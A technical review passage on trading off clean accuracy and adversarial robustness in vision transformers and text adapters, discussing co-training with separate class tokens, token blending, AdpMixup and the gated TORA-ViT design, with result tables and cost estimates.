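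Rebuffi and colleagues also tried layer normalization and group normalization, which process each image on its own and don't use batch statistics. Robustness still collapsed when clean and attacked images shared scales and offsets, and returned when each kind had its own. This contradicts the two-domain hypothesis, under which these methods should work without any separation. Xie and Yuille had found that group normalization needed no separation, but they used targeted attacks, which push an image towards one particular wrong class. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their own stronger, untargeted attack.

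*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) confirms that two sets of scales and offsets perform about as well as two full BatchNorm layers. It replaces the two-domain hypothesis with a "two-task" one, in which the network needs private parameters because it has two different tasks. This would explain why the private parameters need not be in the normalization layers.

### Two class tokens in one network

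Rebuffi and colleagues divide the parameters into a large shared set $\psi$ and two small private sets, $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$. The co-training loss is

$$\alpha\, L\big(f(x;\psi\cup\phi_{\text{clean}}),y\big) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\psi\cup\phi_{\text{adv}}),y\big).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the clean images count. Each private set learns from only one of the two terms, while the shared parameters learn from both. After training, the network runs in clean mode with $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ or in robust mode with $\phi_{\text{adv}}$.

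The next table compares different choices of private parameters in a ViT-B/16 with $\alpha = 0.5$. The attack is PGD-40 at 4/255. The ordinary baseline has 82.64% clean accuracy, and the adversarial baseline has 56.19% robust accuracy.

| Private parameters | Number per set | Clean accuracy, clean mode | Clean accuracy, robust mode | Robust accuracy, robust mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.37% | – | 0% |
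| AdvProp | 38,000 | 83.39% | 80.96% | 32.97% |
| Patch embedding | 591,000 | 83.51% | 77.68% | 50.69% |
| Position embedding | 151,000 | 83.65% | 77.75% | 49.99% |
| Layer-norm scales and offsets | 38,000 | 83.63% | 77.65% | 50.02% |
| Class token | 768 | 83.56% | 77.69% | 49.87% |

(The network without private parameters has only one mode.) The four choices below AdvProp perform almost equally well, although the patch embedding has 770 times as many parameters as the class token. A second class token adds only 768 parameters to a network of 86 million, but that is enough to switch between two very different classifiers. In clean mode the network is 0.92 points more accurate than an ordinary one, but its robust accuracy is 0.01%. AdvProp's robustness is probably low because it trains on targeted attacks, which are easier to resist.

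The class token's influence is surprising because this network's classification head does not use it. Like an input prompt, the token can affect the patches only through self-attention. Input prompts did badly in the experiments of Eskandar and colleagues, but those experiments used a frozen backbone. In this network, the shared weights were trained to respond to the token.

A fine-tuning test on five smaller datasets supports this explanation. Starting from the robust mode of a co-trained network, Rebuffi and colleagues trained only a new head, which gave an average clean accuracy of 72.65%. When they also trained the class token, the average rose to 80.17%. With an ordinarily pretrained network, the same change raised the average only from 78.76% to 79.42%.

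### Choosing the loss weight and the training attack

The weight $\alpha$ affects both modes. The stronger mixture is the same AutoAttack combination as in the baseline tests.

| $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy, clean mode | Stronger mixture, robust mode | PGD-40, robust mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (purely adversarial) | 76.88% | 54.15% | 56.19% |
| 0.1 | 82.38% | 53.98% | 56.09% |
| 0.2 | 83.19% | 53.24% | 55.46% |
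| 0.3 | 83.46% | 51.37% | 53.73% |
| 0.4 | 83.76% | 49.55% | 52.19% |

Raising $\alpha$ above 0.4 made both modes worse. Rebuffi and colleagues used 0.4 for most later tests because it gave the highest clean accuracy. Lower values seem preferable when robustness matters. At 0.1, a single network comes within 0.3 points of an ordinarily trained one in clean mode and within 0.2 points of an adversarially trained one in robust mode.

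The two accuracies in each row come from different modes. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the clean mode has 83.76% clean accuracy and 0.02% robust accuracy, while the robust mode has 78.25% clean accuracy and 52.19% robust accuracy. No single setting of the network has both 83.76% clean accuracy and 52.19% robust accuracy. The user has to choose a mode before knowing whether someone has tampered with the image.

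Training with attacks that use fewer steps can ruin the robust mode. Rebuffi and colleagues normally used two-step PGD, but also tried two one-step methods, Fast-AT and N-FGSM, which are variants of FGSM with a random starting point. With the step sizes that their inventors recommend, 1.25 and 1.5 times the radius, catastrophic overfitting reduced robust accuracy to 0%. In the first version of the paper, they also reported that these runs had only about 81% clean accuracy in clean mode, lower than with ordinary training. They suggested that perturbations that no longer fool the robust mode also stop helping the clean mode.

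The published version adds runs with smaller steps, which avoid the collapse. Fast-AT reached 48.49% robust accuracy with a step equal to the radius, and N-FGSM reached 47.76% with a step of 0.75 times the radius. Two-step PGD reached 49.87% and five-step PGD 50.27%. Clean accuracy was about 83.6% in all four runs. One-step attacks are therefore usable here only if the step size is chosen carefully.

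### Mixing the tokens

The two private sets have the same shape, so a user can average them:

$$f\big(x;\ \psi\cup(\beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

If an entry of the clean token is 0.8 and the same entry of the adversarial token is −0.2, then $\beta = 0.4$ gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.2. Rebuffi and colleagues call the resulting network an adversarial model soup. It takes no more compute to run than an ordinary ViT-B/16. The next table shows the results for $\alpha = 0.4$ under PGD-40 and, for comparison, the results of averaging all the weights of an ordinary and an adversarial network that were trained separately.

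| $\beta$ | Token blend, clean | Token blend, robust | Separate networks, clean | Separate networks, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.25% | 52.19% | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| 0.1 | 78.63% | 51.73% | 28.72% | 8.56% |
| 0.2 | 79.14% | 50.79% | 1.38% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 79.74% | 48.88% | 0.21% | 0.00% |
| 0.4 | 80.50% | 44.91% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| 0.5 | 81.49% | 33.01% | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 82.38% | 11.65% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
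| 0.7 | 83.05% | 2.16% | 1.72% | 0.09% |
| 0.8 | 83.54% | 0.34% | 43.25% | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 83.69% | 0.06% | 78.56% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 83.76% | 0.02% | 82.64% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy changes smoothly between the modes, which fits Rebuffi and colleagues' description of the transition, but robust accuracy drops sharply partway through. Raising the blending weight from 0 to 0.3 adds 1.5 points of clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by 3.3 points. Between 0.4 and 0.6, clean accuracy rises by another 1.9 points while robust accuracy falls by 33, more than half of the network's original robustness.

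For large $\beta$, the blend is less robust than a random choice between the two modes with the same clean accuracy. Using the clean mode for a random 75% of pictures and the robust mode for the rest gives a clean accuracy of 0.75 × 83.76% + 0.25 × 78.25% = 82.38%, the same as the blend at $\beta$ = 0.6. If the attacker gets only one attempt and cannot predict the choice, the robust accuracy is at least 0.25 × 52.19%, or about 13%, compared with 11.65% for the blend. At 0.4 the blend is far better than a random choice, which would have only about 31% robust accuracy for the same clean accuracy. The useful values of $\beta$ are therefore those up to about 0.5. These robust accuracies may be somewhat high, because they come from PGD-40 alone, and the stronger mixture of attacks took another 2.6 points off the pure robust mode.

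The blend at 0.4 suggests that the 0% in the comparison of adapters reflects a failure of training more than a limit on what the network can represent. After mixing, the network has a single class token and no private parameters, yet it reaches 80.50% clean and 44.91% robust accuracy. One set of parameters can evidently achieve both, but co-training without private parameters did not find one. Rebuffi and colleagues saw robust accuracy collapse during such training at radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, but not at 0.5/255.

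The weight can also lie outside the range from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy was 83.81% at $\beta = 1.05$, and robust accuracy was 52.26% at $\beta = -0.05$. These gains of 0.05 and 0.07 points have no practical value, since they amount to about 25 and 35 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but they show that the network still works with tokens slightly beyond the two it trained with.

Rebuffi and colleagues found that an ensemble gives a better Pareto frontier than the blend. The ensemble runs each image through the network twice, once in each mode, and averages the predicted probabilities, which doubles the computation.

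### Why averaging works when most weights are shared

Averaging the weights of the two separately trained networks lost what each had learned. At $\beta = 0.5$, the averaged network classified 0.14% of clean images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Part of the reason is that the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units of an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output. One network may therefore respond to fur with its tenth unit and another with its five-hundredth, so averaging their weights position by position combines unrelated units.

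Both modes of the co-trained network use the same units and differ only in the token, so averaging the tokens cannot mix up the features. This does not fully explain the good results at 0.3 or 0.4, because the network never trained with an intermediate token. The clean and adversarial tokens are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.14, so a blend is not a small variation on either. Rebuffi and colleagues offer only an intuition that sharing parameters makes averaging possible, and they leave the theory to future work. Their best evidence is that blending the other private parameters, such as the patch embedding, worked equally well.

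As an alternative to sharing, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues later combined the parameters of robust models to balance robustness to different kinds of attack (*Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, 2023).

### Accuracy on unusual pictures

Rebuffi and colleagues also tested the blends on eight image datasets: ImageNet, a relabelled version of it, a newly collected version, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C, drawings and conflict stimuli. The blend with $\beta = 0.9$ had the highest average accuracy, 61.23%. The ordinary and adversarial baselines both averaged about 56%, and an ensemble of the two averaged 58.99%.

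This improvement comes almost entirely from co-training rather than blending. The pure clean mode already averages 61.18%, and blending adds a negligible 0.05 points, especially since Rebuffi and colleagues picked the best $\beta$ on the test pictures themselves. Blending matters more for a particular kind of picture. Accuracy on ImageNet-R is highest at $\beta = 0.5$ (55.64%), while the robust mode is most accurate on conflict stimuli (56.48%) and the clean mode on ImageNet-A (38.37%).

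Accuracy on ImageNet-A is ten points above the ordinary baseline, whereas purely adversarial training cuts it to less than half the baseline. Training the shared weights on attacked images evidently helps with clean ones. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, co-training may add robust features while letting the clean mode keep the fragile ones.

Co-training also helped smaller transformers on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, co-training with a radius of 2/255 raised clean accuracy from 94.63% to 97.07%. The effect depends on the radius. On DMLab, a set of scenes from a 3D game environment, a radius of 1/255 raised clean accuracy from 55.66% to 58.94%, but 8/255 lowered it to 53.64%.

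### The cost of training from scratch

Changing $\beta$ requires no retraining, but everything else about the balance is fixed during training. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the whole network for 300 epochs on ImageNet. Each batch needed four passes: two for the attack, one for the clean loss and one for the adversarial loss. This took about four times the computation of ordinary training. A developer who already has an ordinary pretrained transformer cannot simply add an adversarial token, because its weights were not trained to respond to one.

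Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, try to avoid this drawback by training a few extra tokens for a publicly available vision transformer without changing its weights. They report much better robustness to white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the network's gradients, with no loss of performance on the original tasks. They keep the new tokens private and mainly defend against attackers who prepare perturbations on the public network, though an attacker who also had the tokens would be harder to resist.

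### Choosing the blend for each input

In the token blend, the user picks one $\beta$ for all pictures. Rebuffi and colleagues suggested that later work could choose $\beta$ automatically for each picture. Nguyen and Le (2024) did this for text classifiers in *Adapters Mixup*. They froze BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models, and trained one bottleneck adapter on clean texts and another on texts in which an attack had replaced or misspelled words. They then averaged the adapters with the same formula as the token blend.

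Their method, AdpMixup, sets $\beta$ by how uncertain the adapters are about the input. It measures the uncertainty of the clean adapter's prediction by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The method compares this value with the lowest and highest entropy on 100 clean training texts:

$$\beta_{\text{clean}} = \frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}} .$$

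Suppose these limits are 0.01 and 0.69. A prediction of 99% against 1% has an entropy of 0.056 and gives a weight of 0.93, which strongly favors the clean adapter. A prediction of 60% against 40% has an entropy of 0.673 and gives a weight of 0.03, which strongly favors the adversarial adapter. The final $\beta$ is the average of this weight and a similar one from the adversarial adapter's entropy.

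The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy on five text tasks, with attacks that replace words.

| Method | Clean texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapter only | 91.7% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial adapter only | 55.7% | 69.8% |
| One model trained on both kinds of text | 89.8% | 65.6% |
| Average of two whole models | 77.1% | 59.8% |
| Average of the two adapters | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| AdpMixup | 91.6% | 71.4% |

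Averaging the adapters worked far better than averaging whole models, which supports the view that shared weights make averaging possible. Nguyen and Le trained the two adapters separately, so averaging does not require co-training if the backbone is frozen. Choosing $\beta$ for each text added another 4.7 points of accuracy on attacked texts and 1 point on clean ones. With BERT, AdpMixup reached 66.4% on attacked texts, less than the adversarial adapter's 69.2%, but its clean accuracy was 22 points higher.

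Choosing $\beta$ takes extra computation because the method must first run the adapters separately to measure their entropy. It needs an adversarial adapter for each known attack, so the computation grows with the number of attacks. Nguyen and Le reduced this computation by using the clean adapter alone whenever its weight was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, this rule missed a quarter of the attacked texts and lowered overall accuracy from 88.3% to 85.6%.

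The entropy rule would be risky for images. It assumes that the clean adapter's predictions have high entropy on attacked inputs, but attacked images often produce wrong answers with high confidence. The rule would then favor the clean adapter when it is wrong. Nguyen and Le measured robustness on datasets of attacked texts, using attacks that can query a model but have no access to its gradients. An attacker with access to the whole system could search for inputs that cause the clean adapter to make errors while keeping its entropy low.

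## Two adapters joined by a gate: the TORA-ViT design

Nguyen and Le mixed their two text adapters with a fixed formula. For images, Li and Xu (2023), in *Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers*, had already trained a small network to do the mixing. Their design, TORA-ViT, keeps the weights of an ordinary pretrained ViT-B/16 unchanged. After the MLP in each of the 12 blocks, it adds an accuracy adapter, a robustness adapter and a gate (a "gated fusion module") that combines the two adapters' outputs for the next block. A number called λ sets how much the gate's training favours robustness.

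### From a frozen block to the two adapters

Let $z$ be the table of 197 tokens that a frozen block outputs, with the class token $z_1$ in the first row. Both adapters receive the same patches, but TORA-ViT replaces the class token with a separate one for each adapter:

$$a = \psi_A\big([\mathrm{ACC}],\, z_2,\dots,z_{197}\big), \qquad r = \psi_R\big([\mathrm{ROB}],\, z_2,\dots,z_{197}\big).$$

Here $\psi_A$ is the accuracy adapter and $\psi_R$ is the robustness adapter. The accuracy token [ACC] and the robustness token [ROB] come from the previous block's adapters, and the first rows of $a$ and $r$ are the updated tokens for the next block.

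The adapters are bottleneck adapters of the kind Neil Houlsby and colleagues introduced for text in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019). Houlsby's group put one after the attention part of each block and another after the MLP, while Li and Xu put adapters only after the MLP.

One adapter is called accurate and the other robust because of the loss that trains each one, not because of anything in the architecture. From the second block on, both adapters work on patches that already contain a mixture of their earlier outputs, so they are not separate networks.

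### How the gate mixes the two outputs

The gate is a form of attention in which the queries come from the frozen block, and the keys and values come from the adapters. For every pair of positions $m$ and $n$, it computes one score per adapter:

$$s_A[m,n] = (z_m W_Q)\cdot(a_n W_K), \qquad s_R[m,n] = (z_m W_Q)\cdot(r_n W_K).$$

The two adapters share the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. With 197 tokens, each adapter has 197 × 197 = 38,809 scores in every block. A softmax then turns the two scores for each pair of positions into two weights that add up to 1:

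$$w_A = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_R}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_R)}} = \sigma(s_A - s_R), \qquad w_R = 1 - w_A.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A softmax over two adapters gives each one a weight equal to the sigmoid of its score minus the other's. Scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 101 and 100. Equal scores give 0.5 each, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993 and 0.007, which is close to using only one adapter.

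Because the adapters share $W_K$, this difference simplifies to

$$s_A[m,n] - s_R[m,n] = (z_m W_Q)\cdot\big((a_n - r_n)W_K\big).$$

The gate's weights thus depend only on how the two adapters' versions of a token differ. If both adapters learned the same transformation and had the same class token, every weight would be 0.5 for every image.

Li and Xu omit the divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ used in ordinary attention. Without it, random keys and queries of length 768 with entries of variance 1 give scores with a standard deviation of about 28, enough to push nearly all the weights to 0 or 1. Training can avoid this by making $W_Q$ and $W_K$ smaller, but omitting the divisor makes the gate more sensitive to its starting values.

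The gate next uses the weights to add up the adapters' outputs from all positions, and adds the result to the block's own output:

$$o_m = \sum_{n=1}^{197}\big(w_A[m,n]\,a_n + w_R[m,n]\,r_n\big)W_V, \qquad h_m = z_m + \mathrm{LN}(o_m).$$

The table $h$ is the input of the next frozen block. (The published equations transpose the weight tables, which would attach each weight to the token that supplied the query instead of the one that supplied the key. This may be a slip in notation, and the points below hold either way.)

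The two weights for any pair of positions add up to 1, so every patch has the same total influence on every token. The gate cannot ignore a patch of background, for example. It can only choose whether to use the accuracy adapter's version of that patch or the robustness adapter's version. Replacing $w_R$ with $1-w_A$ makes this clearer:

$$o_m = \sum_n r_n W_V + \sum_n w_A[m,n]\,(a_n - r_n)W_V.$$

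The first sum is the same for all 197 tokens, so any difference in what the gate adds to each token comes from the second sum, which depends on the differences between the adapters.

In ordinary attention, the weights behind each output token add up to 1, but here they add up to 197, so $o_m$ can become very large. Layer normalization brings it back to a standard range. *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (2024) describes a similar arrangement in Slot Attention, a module that divides an input's tokens among a few vectors called slots. The softmax makes the slots compete for each token, and layer normalization of the resulting sums is meant to keep the attention stable.

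Layer normalization usually starts with a scale of 1, so the gate would add a vector of standard size to every token even if the adapters' outputs were tiny. With that scale, the gate would change the pretrained network's behaviour from the start of training, unlike an adapter that starts at zero.

### From the two tokens to one prediction

After the twelfth block, each of the two class tokens has its own classification head, and the network averages their predictions:

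$$\hat{y} = \tfrac12 f_{\mathrm{ACC}}([\mathrm{ACC}]) + \tfrac12 f_{\mathrm{ROB}}([\mathrm{ROB}]).$$

TORA-ViT averages the probabilities from its accuracy head and robustness head with equal weight, whatever the value of λ, even when the model is trained for robustness. If the accuracy head gave "tabby cat" a probability of 90% and the robustness head gave it 60%, the average would be 75%. The gate sets the balance between accuracy and robustness by changing the features that reach both heads.

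The published equations leave out at least one step. A bottleneck adapter works on each token separately, and each adapter passes its class token directly to the adapter in the next block. According to the equations, the final accuracy token would then depend only on its starting value and the 12 accuracy adapters, not on the image. The same is true of the robustness token, so the network would give the same answer for every image. The actual program must bring information from the patches into the two tokens somewhere, perhaps by taking them from the gate's output, but the paper does not describe this step. Anyone reproducing the design would have to find out what the step is or choose their own.

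### How this differs from ordinary attention and AdapterFusion

Li and Xu adapted their gate from an earlier design for text. Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *AdapterFusion*, wanted a language model to reuse what it had learned on one task for another. They first trained a separate adapter for each of 16 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Then they froze all 16 and trained a fusion layer to combine them for one target task. For each token $t$, the layer computes

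$$w_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big((h_t W_Q)\cdot(z_{t,i} W_K)\big), \qquad o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i\, z_{t,i} W_V,$$

where $h_t$ is the block's output for that token and $z_{t,i}$ is the output of adapter $i$ for the same token. The softmax runs over the adapters.

With BERT as the frozen model, fusion raised average accuracy over the 16 tasks from 76.05% to 77.33%. The gains were largest on tasks with few training examples. On RTE, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 71.04% to 76.82%. On tasks that gained nothing from the other adapters, the fusion layer mostly gave a high weight to the task's own adapter.

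Li and Xu describe AdapterFusion as attention at the level of adapters, and their own method as attention at the level of patches. This is a little misleading, because in AdapterFusion Pfeiffer and colleagues compute new weights for every token in every block, so an adapter can have a high weight for one word and a low weight for the next. But AdapterFusion cannot use an adapter's output at one position to update the token at another. In TORA-ViT, each token draws on the outputs of both adapters at all 197 positions.

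An invented example with three patches shows the difference. The query comes from patch 1, and each cell lists the accuracy adapter's value, then the robustness adapter's.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Ordinary attention, separate for each adapter | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.24 and 0.33 | 0.09 and 0.33 |
| AdapterFusion | 0.73 and 0.27 | not used | not used |
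| TORA-ViT | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.27 and 0.73 |

In AdapterFusion and TORA-ViT, the two adapters' weights in each cell of the attention matrix add up to 1, so one adapter can have more weight than the other. Ordinary attention normalises the weights across patches instead, so each adapter's weights add up to 1 across a row. Both adapters would then always have the same total weight.

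The two methods also have different aims. Pfeiffer and colleagues train each fusion layer for one task with one loss, using the other adapters to help with that task. The gate in TORA-ViT has to balance two conflicting losses.

### Two phases of training

In the first phase, Li and Xu alternate between two problems:

$$\min_{\Psi_A,\,\Phi}\; L_{\mathrm{ACC}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\Psi_R,\,\Phi}\; L_{\mathrm{ROB}}.$$

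$\Psi_A$ stands for all 12 accuracy adapters, $\Psi_R$ for all 12 robustness adapters and $\Phi$ for all 12 gates. $L_{\mathrm{ACC}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean images, and $L_{\mathrm{ROB}}$ is the loss on attacked images. This phase lasts six epochs (passes through the ImageNet training set), three for each loss. The attack is FGSM at a radius of 1/255, a quarter of the usual test radius for ImageNet.

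Both losses use the complete network's prediction. While the robustness adapters train, the accuracy adapters stay in the network and affect its prediction, so each set learns to work with the other. The gates train on both losses. Pfeiffer and colleagues, by contrast, train their fusion layers only after the adapters have been trained.

According to Li and Xu, alternating training easily biases the gates towards whichever loss they are training on at the time. The second phase corrects this. It freezes both sets of adapters and trains only the gates for three more epochs, on both losses together:

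$$\min_{\Phi}\; \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{ROB}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\mathrm{ACC}}.$$

λ sets how much the robust loss counts relative to the clean loss. Suppose a small change to the gates would lower the robust loss by 0.3 and raise the clean loss by 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the total falls by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10, so training pushes the gates in that direction. With λ = 0.1, the total rises by 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06, so training pushes them in the opposite direction. At λ = 0.25, the total would not change. Li and Xu tested five values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the higher values gave more robust networks with lower clean accuracy.

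λ appears only in this loss and not in the finished network, so a user who wants a different balance has to train new gates by running the second phase again. In the token blend of Rebuffi and colleagues, the user can change the weight β from one picture to the next without any training. Adding a constant to the score difference inside each sigmoid might give TORA-ViT a similar control, since it would shift all the weights towards one adapter. However, the later blocks would then receive mixtures that did not occur in training, and Li and Xu did not test this.

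The first phase does not depend on λ, so several versions can share the same adapters. Each version still needs its own gates.

One advantage the gate does have over a fixed β is that its weights depend on the image. *Vision Neural Architecture Designs for Improved Robustness and Accuracy*, a University of Sydney thesis that includes TORA-ViT, describes this as a dynamic balance based on the input. For a given λ, the gate can use mostly the accuracy adapter for one image, or one part of an image, and mostly the robustness adapter for another.

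An attacker can try to influence these weights, just as they can with the entropy rule of Nguyen and Le. TORA-ViT's training attack computes its gradients through the whole network, including the gates, so training makes the gates resistant to some of these attempts. But the training uses only one-step attacks at a very small radius.

### The gate is the main expense

Li and Xu compared the computational requirements of TORA-ViT with those of three other ways of adapting the same frozen network. A GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations, and the figures are for a single image.

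| Method | Parameters | GFLOPs per image | GPU hours for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head only | 88.1 million | 17.6 | 15.55 |
| One new adapter per block | 88.3 million | 17.8 | 15.55 |
| Two adapters per block with AdapterFusion | 111.2 million | 24.9 | 19.63 |
| TORA-ViT | 111.2 million | 26.0 | 19.82 |

The model in the first row is slightly larger than a plain ViT-B/16, for which PyTorch's documentation, *torchvision.models.vit b 16*, lists 86,567,656 parameters and 17.56 GFLOPs. Two more 1,000-class heads, with 769,000 parameters each, would bring the total to 88.1 million, so Li and Xu probably counted both new heads.

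The adapters themselves are tiny. Adding one to every block takes only about 0.2 million parameters, which corresponds to a width of about ten. The gate is much larger. Li and Xu do not state the size of its matrices, but if $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each map 768 numbers to 768, the 12 gates contain

$$12 \times 3 \times 768^2 \approx 21.2 \text{ million}$$

parameters. That is 92% of the 23.1 million that separate TORA-ViT from the version with only a new head.

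The reported computation also fits this size. In each block, the gate computes one set of queries, two sets of keys and two sets of values. Over 12 blocks, these five projections of 197 tokens take about 7.0 billion multiplications. Computing the scores for all pairs of tokens and adding up the weighted values takes another 1.4 billion. The total of 8.4 billion equals the difference between 26.0 and 17.6 GFLOPs. AdapterFusion needs the same projections but no scores between different positions, so it takes only slightly less computation.

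Large fusion layers are a known drawback of this approach. *I2I* (2023), a paper on initializing adapters, estimates that AdapterFusion adds 20 to 40% of the pretrained transformer's parameters for every new task. TORA-ViT's gates have an estimated 21.2 million parameters, about 25% of a ViT-B/16. Supporting five values of λ would require storing about 106 million parameters for the gates alone, more than the whole backbone. The gates therefore remove much of the storage saving that adapters usually bring.

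The extra computation also continues after training, because the gate runs on every image. TORA-ViT needs 48% more operations per image than the plain network, while the token blend adds none.

Training, however, takes little compute. Li and Xu do not name their graphics card, so the 20 GPU hours are hard to compare with other work, but the number of passes through the network can be estimated. A clean epoch takes one forward and backward pass per picture, an adversarial epoch with a one-step attack takes two, and a joint epoch takes three. With three epochs of each kind, the total is 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 18 passes per picture. Rebuffi and colleagues needed four passes in each of 300 epochs, or 1,200, but they trained from scratch, whereas TORA-ViT relies on earlier pretraining by others. For a developer who already has a good ordinary ViT-B/16, the short training is the strongest practical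 argument for the design.

### Which parts of the design help

The same comparison gives some idea of what the gate contributes. The robust accuracies below are for PGD-5 at 1/255.

| Method | Clean, λ = 0.1 | Robust, λ = 0.1 | Clean, λ = 0.9 | Robust, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head only | 80.2% | 15.5% | 79.0% | 16.3% |
| One new adapter per block | 82.5% | 15.1% | 72.3% | 30.1% |
| AdapterFusion | 82.2% | 22.6% | 79.5% | 55.3% |
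| TORA-ViT | 84.1% | 23.3% | 80.3% | 57.5% |

Changing λ has little effect on a new head, because the frozen features beneath it stay the same. It has more effect on a single adapter, but at λ = 0.9 the adapter loses ten points of clean accuracy and reaches only 30.1% robust accuracy. The two methods with a gate have higher clean and robust accuracy at this setting.

Li and Xu attribute the gain to treating the two kinds of features separately. It could equally well come from size, since the single adapter adds about 0.2 million parameters and the gated designs add about 23 million. One adapter per block with a width of about 1,250 would have as many parameters as two adapters and a gate. Without a comparison against that design, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the gating.

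The comparison between TORA-ViT and AdapterFusion is fairer, since they have the same number of parameters. TORA-ViT is better in every column, by 0.8 to 1.9 points on clean images and by 0.7 to 2.2 points under attack. Mixing across positions therefore seems to help, but much less than going from one adapter to two adapters with a gate.

In the paper's supplement, Li and Xu compare three ways of applying the softmax, which they identify only by their position in a diagram. The second row is almost certainly AdapterFusion, because each of its values lies between AdapterFusion's results for λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9. Lower values are better in the last column.

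| Softmax | Clean | PGD-5, 1/255 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across tokens (ordinary attention) | 77.9% | 23.9% | 20.5% | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| Across adapters, same token (AdapterFusion) | 81.6% | 37.1% | 28.3% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| Across adapters, every pair of tokens (TORA-ViT) | 83.7% | 38.0% | 39.2% | 56.3% | 34.4% |

Most of the robustness gained by changing the softmax comes from making the adapters compete. Replacing ordinary attention with AdapterFusion's softmax adds 13.2 points under PGD, and TORA-ViT's version adds only another 0.9. Each method has only one reported figure, so the 0.9-point difference could easily be chance variation between training runs. The improvement of almost 11 points on ImageNet-A is much less likely to be chance. Weighting every pair of tokens therefore mainly helps on unusual photographs and corrupted pictures,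 not under attack.

Li and Xu also tried adding their modules to only some of the blocks, with λ = 0.5. The second column gives an estimate of the size of the gates, based on the same 768-wide matrices.

| Blocks with modules | Gate parameters | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 21.2 million | 83.7% | 39.2% | 56.3% | 34.4% |
| Last 6 | 10.6 million | 82.8% | 32.2% | 51.5% | 37.4% |
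| Last 1 | 1.8 million | 80.5% | 24.8% | 45.2% | 45.8% |

Fitting adapters and gates in only the last six blocks halves the total size of the gates and lowers clean accuracy by less than a point, though accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R falls more. This experiment includes no attacks, and robust accuracy may fall by much more than clean accuracy, because a perturbation would pass through six frozen, vulnerable blocks before any adapter could respond. The prompts of Eskandar and colleagues also suggest that adapting the early layers matters, since they worked much better once the patch embedding was trainable too. A developer who wants smaller gates could also keep them in all 12 blocks and make their matrices narrower, an option that Li and Xu did not report testing.

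## What TORA-ViT achieves and how far its attack tests can be trusted

Li and Xu trained TORA-ViT on ImageNet with five values of λ. They tested each version on clean images, under two attacks with a radius of 1/255, and on three variants of ImageNet. FGSM covers the radius in one step, and PGD-5 takes five steps of 0.5/255. Lower values are better in the last column.

| λ | Clean | FGSM | PGD-5 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C error |
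|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 48.4% | 23.3% | 46.7% | 57.6% | 31.7% |
| 0.3 | 84.0% | 51.9% | 33.8% | 42.5% | 56.7% | 32.9% |
| 0.5 | 83.7% | 54.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% | 56.3% | 34.4% |
| 0.7 | 81.1% | 65.8% | 51.0% | 23.7% | 54.3% | 41.6% |
| 0.9 | 80.3% | 74.2% | 57.5% | 22.2% | 53.7% | 41.6% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy under PGD rises by 34 points while clean accuracy falls by less than 4. Taken at face value, that is a gain of about nine points of robustness for each point of clean accuracy lost.

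However, raising λ has uneven effects. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 10.6 points of accuracy under PGD and lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 13 points under PGD, but it lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by 15.5, and increases the ImageNet-C error by 7. The five versions form two groups, one with λ up to 0.5 and one with λ from 0.7. A developer who wants 82.5% clean accuracy would have to train new gates for several values of λ between 0.5 and 0.7, and might find that none of them reaches that accuracy.

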